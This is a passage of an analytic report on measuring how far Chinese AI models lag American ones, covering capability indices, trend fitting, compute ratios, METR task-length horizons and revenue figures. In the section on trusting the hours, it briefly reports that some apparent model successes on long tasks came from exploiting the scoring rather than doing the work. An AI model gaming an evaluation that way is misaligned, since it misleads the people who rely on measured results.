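The proof covers one scale at a time, and other tests can rank the models differently. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), gives an extreme case. Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model on a web design leaderboard, so it had no lag there. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

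The lag also depends on which versions of a model count. Leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation per answer, cuts the lag from 4.4–5.3 months to 2.8–4.4, because the first American model above Kimi K3 is then GPT-5.5, from April 23, and the last one below it is GPT-5.4, from March 5. But the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's developer ran every benchmark at maximum effort, typically with far more text per answer than its American rivals use on similar tests.

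Release dates are a further choice, since a company may use a model internally for weeks before selling it. Counting from internal availability changes the lag as follows:

internal lag = release lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Each delay is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company launched the model on April 7, six weeks later. If a Chinese developer released a matching model two weeks after finishing it, the internal lag would be four weeks longer than the release lag. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month.

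A model that a company never releases is a bigger problem, because it doesn't appear in the data. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low because the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### Nearest model or fitted trend

Analysts can measure the lag against the nearest American models or against a trend line through many of them. The table gives both lags for the three Chinese models from the previous section, as of each model's release date. The lags are calculated from Epoch AI's September data and the straight line it fitted to American frontier models since September 2024.

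| Chinese model | Release | Lag by nearest models | Lag by fitted trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 7.5–8.0 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 5.0–6.4 months | 7.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | 5.1 months |

The lag shrank twice when measured by the nearest models, but first grew and then shrank when measured by the trend. The two methods disagree about April because American progress was uneven. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the models just before it scored below the trend line in autumn 2025, so the frontier reached Kimi K2.6's level about two months later than the line implies.

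A trend line is less sensitive to the luck of a single release and lets an analyst estimate whether the lag is growing. scaling01 prefers it for those reasons, but concedes that the result depends on the type of curve and that the line can hide a real break in progress. With a trend line, the lag can also change when the scores are rescaled.

Errors in the scores matter more than either choice. Even if we treat the American scores as exact, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 corresponds to a lag of about three to eight months. The change between December and July could therefore be partly or wholly noise.

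The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because between releases the follower's best score stays the same and its lag grows by one day every day. On July 15, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, and the lag was between 7.1 and 7.9 months. The next day, Kimi K3 replaced it as the best Chinese model, and the lag fell to between 4.4 and 5.3 months. By September 1, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model in the index, and the lag had grown to between 5.9 and 6.8 months. An estimate made on the day of a strong Chinese release measures the lag at its lowest, so it shouldn't be compared with an average over many months.

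### Converting months into points

The formula that connects the score gap and the lag also works for a leader whose pace varies, if we average the pace over the lag:

score gap = leader's average pace × lag

Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 index points a year with ordinary language models and has risen by 14 a year with reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024. A follower that stays seven months behind trails by 3.5 points at the old pace (6 × 7/12) and 8.2 points at the new one (14 × 7/12), so the score gap more than doubles while the time lag stays constant.

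The switch from the old pace to the new one would look even more dramatic. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the older line, a jump worth about nine months of progress at the old pace. If a follower copied this path seven months later, the gap would rise to almost 13 points, then fall to 8.2 on the day the follower made the same jump. Someone watching the scores would report a rapidly growing lead followed by a sudden recovery. China actually made the jump sooner. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-mini, and scored 3 points higher.

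The formula also explains how the score gap and the lag can move in opposite directions, so that China falls behind on one measure while catching up on the other. On December 1, 2025, the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 6.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. By April 23, 2026, the gap between the two countries' best models had grown to 10.7 points, while the lag by nearest models had fallen from almost eight months to about six. The Americans had gained the 6.6 points over almost eight months and the 10.7 points over about six, so their average pace had roughly doubled, from just under 1 point a month to just under 2.

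### Converting months into computing power

The lag has an equally simple connection to the compute ratio. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G every year, and the follower always has 1/r as much. The leader had the follower's present amount when its own was r times smaller. Growth since then has multiplied it by G^lag, with the lag in years, so G^lag = r. Taking logarithms gives

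lag = ln r / ln G

If capability depends only on effective compute, this is also the lag in capability. A ratio equal to one year's growth always gives a lag of one year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag at a ratio of 3 | Lag at a ratio of 10 | Lag at a ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9.5 months | 19.9 months | 29.4 months |
| 14-fold | 5.0 months | 10.5 months | 15.5 months |
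| 50-fold | 3.4 months | 7.1 months | 10.4 months |

The middle row uses the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for a leading developer. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 4.7. The ratio has to include any private advantage in algorithms, so it can differ from the ratio of chips.

Each column of the table shows that faster growth shortens the lag even if the follower gains no ground in computing power. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that export controls have stopped restricting China's share of computation.

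When progress speeds up, a stable lag in months can mean that the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown. Suppose scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and faster growth in effective compute explains the whole increase from 6 to 14 points a year. If the ratio between the leader's and the follower's effective compute had stayed constant, the score gap would have stayed at 3.5 points and the lag would have fallen from seven months to three. A lag that stayed at seven months would therefore mean that the ratio had grown. thezvi made the same point informally about Kimi K3, which trailed by fewer months than earlier Chinese models, but thezvi noted that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each month.

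If the follower's effective compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the lag grows without limit. For example, the developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 a year increases its effective compute 3.9-fold a year against the leader's 14-fold, so its lag grows by almost six months every year. It is 4.8 years behind after ten years and 9.7 years behind after 20, while the difference in loss has shrunk from 0.09 to 0.01. The theorem about "meek" measures concerns the score gap, so it gives no reason to expect the time lag to close.

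### Estimates for China and for open-weight models

Epoch AI's figure of seven months is the average lag across every day from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and counted back to the last time the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, released in March 2023. The one-point allowance favors the Chinese models. One point equaled about two months of progress at the frontier's old pace and equals less than one month at its new pace.

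CAISI's figure of about eight months is for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and comes from trend lines fitted to the combined scores of each country's best released models. Epoch AI's index gives a similar lag of 8.5 to 10.4 months for V4 Pro, which scores 149.2, between OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5. But Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores 151.0, and its lag was only 5.0 to 6.4 months. So V4 Pro, the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested, may not have been the best in China, although the error margins of the two scores overlap.

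Much of the apparent conflict between the estimates of eight months and five or six months therefore comes from the choice of Chinese model. DeepSeek's own estimate of two months for V4 Pro differs because it is based on different tests of the same model.

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025, it first estimated the lag at about three months (the calculated value was 3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). In its update for January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months.

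The lag between open-weight and closed models is often confused with the lag between China and the United States. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, but Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and some strong open models are American. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the open-weight lag fell to zero until o1-mini appeared. This had no effect on China's lag.

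The rise from three months to four is also hard to interpret because Epoch AI changed its method. The first estimate averaged the horizontal distance between the two curves over all score levels since 2023, while the second averaged it over days in 2026. Averaging over days gives more weight to long periods in which the follower releases nothing new. The change could also be due to chance, since four months is well within the uncertainty interval of the first estimate.

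Epoch AI's update gives an average score gap of 8 points. At a pace of 14 points a year, that gap should equal a lag of almost seven months, but the measured lag is four. Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Epoch AI refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. The score gap has no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, close to what the pace implies.

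| Comparison | Period | Rule for being level | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 2023 to December 2025 | Within one index point | 7 months |
| Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | No statistically significant difference | 3.5 months |
| Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of resamples | 4 months |
| Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | Higher score | 6 months |

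The 5% rule tests whether we can be confident that the closed model was better. The rule that requires a higher score is easier to defend for estimating the size of the lag, because random errors should lengthen the estimate about as often as they shorten it. Under the 5% rule, noisier scores make the follower look closer.

### Kimi K3 on two indices

Before Kimi K3's release, American companies and officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, Axios reported in July. The release set off a dispute over whether China had caught up. In an analysis written within days, scaling01 measured the lag on two combined indices and got two very different results.

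Moonshot AI published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 noted, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser). None tested hacking, biology or very long texts, and none was a serious test of pure mathematics.

The first index was the Intelligence Index, a score from 0 to 100 published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company chooses the weights, and tests of agents and short programming problems account for 58% of the total. Kimi K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had overtaken Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, but not Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months, with a central estimate of 1.5. scaling01 also fitted an S-curve to each country's frontier, which gave a lag of 2.9 months.

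The second was the ECI. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one from benchmark results that Epoch AI and Moonshot AI had released. The score was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, which placed Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Lag by nearest models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
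| Lag between fitted trends | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Projected crossover | Late 2027 | None |

Epoch AI later published a higher official score of 157.3. This score still lies between those of the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged, but the central estimate falls from 5.3 months to 4.9.

Rescaling can't reconcile the two columns, because the indices rank the models differently. Kimi K3 is above Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index and slightly below it on the official ECI, where the gap is well within the margin of error. To check whether the ceiling at 100 explained the result, scaling01 converted the scores to log-odds, which removes the compression near the top. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, still showed faster peak progress than the American companies.

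Another explanation is that developers can see which skills the Artificial Analysis index measures and train for them with reinforcement learning. They can also train on the outputs of American models, and following a known approach may be easier than finding one. scaling01 thinks all of these contributed, along with luck and the choice of the two fastest Chinese developers, but cannot separate their effects. scaling01 sees the index as a useful measure of how much models help with everyday work, and the ECI as the better guide to general ability. A reader who cares about office work and programming could reasonably choose the shorter lag.

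The projected crossover in late 2027 is less reliable than the lags. It comes from extending two fitted curves by more than a year, and one strong release on either side could change the date substantially. By the same method, Moonshot AI alone would overtake Anthropic in February 2027.

Other estimates of Kimi K3's lag varied even more. thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote that it had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which reported his view, has "a couple of weeks" in its headline. That is too short even by the Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3 still trailed a model released more than five weeks earlier.

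### When China will reach the present American level

scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag, using Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic launched that model in April 2026, and Epoch AI had no score for it. The target of 161 is a conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. The trend of the best Chinese models reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, 11 months after the launch.

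Those 11 months run from April 2026 to March 2027, so someone reading the analysis in mid-July had less than eight months left to wait. March 2027 is not a forecast of parity, because American models will have improved by then.

The forecast depends on which trend is extended. Moonshot AI's trend reaches the target after 8.6 months and Z.ai's after 8.8. The 90% range for the national trend is 8.7 to 14.4 months, but it does not include uncertainty in the target score of 161. At Moonshot AI's pace of 13.8 points a year, a true target score of 158 would be reached about two and a half months sooner, and a score of 166 more than four months later.

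Later data don't clearly favor an earlier date. Kimi K3's official score was almost 2 points above its preliminary one, but Fable 5's score also rose, from 160 to 162.5. By September 1, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had reached 161. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, came closest after Kimi K3, with 156.4. In late November, Ahmed was still warning of a possible lag of up to nine months. His warning was about the future, so it doesn't contradict a lag of about five months in July.

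Every such forecast assumes that the forces behind the past trend will continue, and some of those forces come from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 1, 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divided Chinese capabilities into those built on domestic chips, talent and data and those derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and training on the outputs of American models. They asked how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which a trend line can't show. If Chinese developers relied only on their own resources, they would keep their pace and reach the American level on schedule. If they relied mostly on American models, their progress would slow too, and the forward-looking lag would be longer than the trend suggests.

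## Length of task a model can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The scale has no ceiling, and an hour of work is easier to picture than an index point. A follower that stays the same number of months behind on this scale falls further behind in hours as both sides improve.

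### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

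Each AI model then tries every task several times, and METR fits an S-curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length for humans, and a and b are constants estimated for each model. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b). The 80% time horizon is about a fifth as long, so a model that completes five-hour tasks half the time completes one-hour tasks about 80% of the time.

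The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can also succeed much more or less than half the time on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

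From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster in recent years. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the figure at 129 days, a little over four months, as of October 2026.

On the enlarged suite, the horizon was 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

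### Why small differences in error become large differences in length

Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to the required success rate q and solving for n gives

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when errors are rare. At 50% success, −ln q is 0.69, so the length is about 0.69/ε, and halving the error rate ε doubles it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

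| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's error per step | 2% | 0.2% |
| Leader's error per step | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gap in accuracy | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Follower's length at 50% success | 34 steps | 346 steps |
| Leader's length at 50% success | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Gap in length | 35 steps | 347 steps |

The gap in accuracy shrinks tenfold while the gap in length grows tenfold. The leader can complete tasks twice as long at both dates.

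Real models break both assumptions behind the formula. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

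The models made more mistakes after the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, so their errors were not independent. Making the models larger did not fix this. A model that errs early is therefore likely to err again, and its horizon is shorter than its first-step accuracy suggests. Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models in this way.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. Suppose two models both make an error on 1% of steps, so a test of single steps would show no gap between them. If one repairs half of its errors and the other repairs 90%, their rates of uncorrected error are 0.5% and 0.1%, and they can complete about 140 and 690 steps.

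METR's data also fit the simple formula only roughly. If errors were independent, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8), but METR found a ratio of about five. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model always fails some and always completes others. The formula explains why horizons can grow quickly while accuracy barely changes, but it can't be used to convert a benchmark score into hours.

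### A constant lag and a growing gap in hours

If both sides' horizons double at the same pace, the time lag fixes the ratio between them:

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Epoch AI estimated that China lags by seven months on average. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the leader's horizon is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as long as the follower's. In the next table, the leader starts with a horizon of 10 hours. The last row shows success rates on tasks that take a person 10 hours, calculated from METR's fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons.

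| Measure | Start | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's horizon | 10 hours | 80 hours | 640 hours |
| Follower's horizon | 3 hours | 24 hours | 190 hours |
| Time lag | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Ratio of horizons | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Difference in horizons | 7 hours | 56 hours | 450 hours |
| Gap in success on 10-hour tasks | 24 points | 18 points | 5 points |

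The leader's advantage grows for someone who wants to hand over longer and longer projects, but the two models become nearly interchangeable for someone whose jobs always take 10 hours.

The ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's depends on the doubling time. When horizons doubled every seven months, a seven-month lag meant a ratio of 2. METR estimates that they have doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate the same lag would make the ratio 5.3.

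The simulation by Fogelson and colleagues is less favorable to the follower, which advances at only 55% of the leader's speed, so the lag itself grows. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The figures below follow from the simulation's constants.

| Start of year | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Gap in success, one-hour tasks | Gap in success, four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
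| 2026 | 2.7 hours | 37 minutes | 31 points | 25 points |
| 2028 | 30 hours | 2.3 hours | 28 points | 47 points |
| 2030 | 320 hours | 8.3 hours | 13 points | 32 points |
| 2034 | 37,000 hours | 113 hours | 2 points | 5 points |

The gap in horizon keeps widening indefinitely, but the gap in success rate at any task length eventually closes because no model can exceed 100%. The success gap starts to close later for longer tasks. It peaks at 10 percentage points in early 2025 for four-minute tasks, at 34 points in autumn 2026 for one-hour tasks, and in 2028 for four-hour tasks.

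The largest horizons in the table have no clear meaning. As METR (2026) wrote in a note on the method's limitations, most projects that take people months involve working with others, but its suite has no tasks in which a model deals repeatedly with a human. It is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

### Measured horizons of Chinese models

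METR published horizons for six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series in June 2025. The table lists them in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets, beside those of two American models, OpenAI's o1 and o3.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 (0.1–1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 (0.3–2.4) |
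| o1 | December 2024 | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 (1.9–16.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 (1.5–8.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 (1.7–10.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5.3 (2.3–10.9) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 (46–169) | 20 (7–46) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 3.8 (1.1–11.5) |

METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the frontier of late 2024.

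The American lead grew on every measure between January and May 2025. When DeepSeek-R1 came out, the best American horizon was 12 minutes longer than R1's, or 1.5 times as long, and the lag by nearest models was 3.0 to 4.3 months. When R1-0528 came out, the best American horizon was 61 minutes longer, or 3.0 times as long, and the lag was 5.7 to 7.2 months. The intervals are wide, and even those of o3 and R1-0528 overlap. But the models were tested on much the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared and comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest.

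METR may also have underestimated the Chinese models. It spent about one workday per model finding the setup that worked best, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning models had to carry out many additions in a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so these figures don't give the gap at a single date. The ratio between two models also depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 managed about 20 times as many steps as R1, but its horizon in METR's original measurements was only about five times as long (138 minutes against 27).

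Direct evidence for 2026 is scarce. METR added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but its update log listed no more Chinese models through May 2026. The forum user louismegatron noted that the results for the enlarged task suite included no Chinese models.

Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough estimate of the ratio between American and Chinese horizons, since 5 points on the index once corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. By that relation, the best American model's horizon would have been about 4.4 times the best Chinese model's in April 2026, when the gap was 10.7 points, and about twice as long in July, when the gap was 5.2 points. Both figures assume that the relation still holds for models beyond the range that METR can measure well.

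louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match American ones on METR's older suite by trying each task twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, two tries give it a 51% chance of at least one success. However, a second try doesn't help on tasks that a model always fails, and GPT-5's results show that such tasks can be common. Someone also has to recognize which attempt worked, which is easy when an automatic test exists and may otherwise take much of the time saved.

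### How far to trust the hours

The suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

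*How to game the METR plot* argues that, with only 14 tasks in the decisive range, one or two extra successes there could raise a model's horizon significantly. Many of those tasks were hacking challenges and machine-learning problems, and a developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI could train on similar ones.

Errors in the human completion times affect some measures of the lead more than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If such an error multiplies all task lengths equally, it rescales the difference in hours but leaves the ratio of two horizons and the time lag unchanged. The 61-minute gap between o3 and R1-0528 could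 then be anywhere from 27 to 140 minutes.

Equal ratios of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, and that outside this range difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The threefold gap between R1-0528 and o3 lies just above that range, so it probably reflects a larger difference in ability than a gap between 5 and 15 minutes would.

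A lead in software is also weak evidence of a lead in other work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Even in software, the models it tested did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than on automatic tests.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, extends the measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If every model fails such a task, the measured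 gap between them is zero, even if they are far apart in programming.

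## Economic value

A model's time horizon measures the length of the jobs it can finish, but not their value. To express a capability lead in money, an analyst needs a value function, which assigns an amount of money to each level of capability. Depending on the function's shape, the same lead can become more or less valuable as models improve.

### Three shapes of value

The value of some work is limited. Once a model answers routine customer emails correctly almost every time, a better model adds little, so the value function flattens. Suppose such work can be worth at most $100 million a year, and each 10-point gain in capability halves the remaining distance to that maximum.

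In other work, each advance adds more value. A model that can carry out month-long projects may be worth far more than one limited to day-long projects. Suppose the value doubles with every 10 points.

In a winner-take-most market, buyers can switch easily and nearly all of them want the best model. Suppose the best model earns $90 million a year and the runner-up earns $10 million, however much better the best model is.

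In the table, the leader is always exactly 10 points ahead.

| | Follower at 140, leader at 150 | Follower at 150, leader at 160 | Follower at 160, leader at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening: follower and leader | $50M and $75M | $75M and $87.5M | $87.5M and $93.8M |
| Flattening: gap | $25M | $12.5M | $6.3M |
| Rising: follower and leader | $10M and $20M | $20M and $40M | $40M and $80M |
| Rising: gap | $10M | $20M | $40M |
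| Winner-take-most: gap | $80M | $80M | $80M |

In the winner-take-most market, the gap would still be $80 million if the lead shrank to one point, and it would change sign if the follower moved one point ahead.

A real economy contains all three kinds of work, and a task can change from one kind to another. A task that only the best model can do this year may be routine for every model next year. The money gap therefore depends on whether new, harder uses appear faster than old ones become routine.

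Developers collect only part of the value they create. When two models do a job well, competition pushes the price toward the cost of running them. Revenue can then fall even though users benefit as much as before.

### What analysts can observe

Nobody can observe a value function directly, so analysts rely on four kinds of figures.

| Figure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What customers pay a developer | Free use, and any benefit to customers beyond the price |
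| Price per task at equal quality | What a buyer saves by choosing the cheaper of two adequate models | Tasks that only one of the models can do |
| Share of use | Which models people choose | How much each use is worth |
| Adoption by firms | How widely businesses use AI | How much each business gains, and whose model it uses |

Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, prefers revenue as a measure of how far AI has spread. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Revenue is people paying for things they find useful."

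### Revenue as a difference, a ratio and a lag

Company filings give the most reliable figures. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's revenue for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (Caixin, 2026) reports the figures for Z.ai, and *MiniMax revenue surges 283% as enterprise adoption increases* (Cheng, 2026) reports those for MiniMax, another listed Chinese developer. The table converts Z.ai's revenue at 6.75 yuan to the dollar.

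| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,160M | $16,300M |
| Z.ai | $28M | $141M |
| MiniMax | $30M | $117M |
| Anthropic minus Z.ai | $1,130M | $16,160M |
| Anthropic divided by Z.ai | 41 | 115 |
| Anthropic divided by MiniMax | 38 | 140 |

Anthropic's lead grew by every calculation in the table. It kept growing in dollars over the summer, when the company's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

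Annualized revenue, which extrapolates a recent period to a full year, shows a different trend within 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. The January figure for Z.ai comes from a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, summarized in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

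| Annualized revenue | Start of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $30B | $105B |
| Z.ai | $0.074B | $1.6B |
| Difference | $29.9B | $103.4B |
| Ratio | 405 | 66 |

The difference more than tripled, while the ratio fell to a sixth of its earlier value. Moonshot AI's annualized revenue also grew quickly, from $100 million in early March to $300 million in mid-June, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. It passed $1 billion in August, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026).

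These ratios don't contradict the ones from the filings, because the two sets cover different periods. The filings compare one half-year with the same six months of the previous year, and much of the Chinese companies' growth came in the summer of 2026, after those accounts closed.

A lead in revenue can also be measured in time. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and Z.ai reached that level about 18 months later, in early July 2026. According to 36Kr's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍*, Z.ai took five months to grow from $100 million to $1 billion, compared with 15 months for Anthropic. Z.ai's lag had therefore shrunk by 10 months, from about 28 months at $100 million to about 18 months at $1 billion. The ratio between the two companies' revenues was also shrinking, but the gap in dollars was growing.

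But Z.ai is a small part of China's AI industry. Rhodium Group estimated the combined annualized revenue of seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion between March and August, about a tenth of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for about $4 billion and Alibaba for about $2.4 billion. The American total excludes Google and all other American developers, so the gap between the two countries was larger than tenfold.

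### How firm the annualized figures are

Annualized figures depend on the period a company extrapolates from. Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026) explains that MiniMax calculated its annualized figure of $800 million by multiplying one week's revenue in August by 52. That is $67 million a month, although the company had averaged $19 million a month in the first half of the year. Z.ai multiplied its August revenue by 12 to get $1.6 billion. Multiplying its revenue from the last week of August by 52 would have given more than $2 billion.

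DeepSeek is a more extreme case. LatePost cites a report that DeepSeek earned about 475 million yuan ($70 million) in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of $120 million a year. According to Huxiu, its annualized revenue was about $1 billion by late September. Sales may well have risen steeply in between, but the $1 billion figure was still a projection of the new pace over a full year.

American revenue figures depend on how sales through partners are counted. In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, which Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected to $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The $20 billion difference is almost twice the combined annualized revenue of all seven Chinese developers. It also affects which American company is ahead. Anthropic's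 third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, which is well above OpenAI's lower figure but about level with the higher one.

OpenAI's figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) cited insiders who blamed unchanged customer spending and the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2.

### Price for the same work

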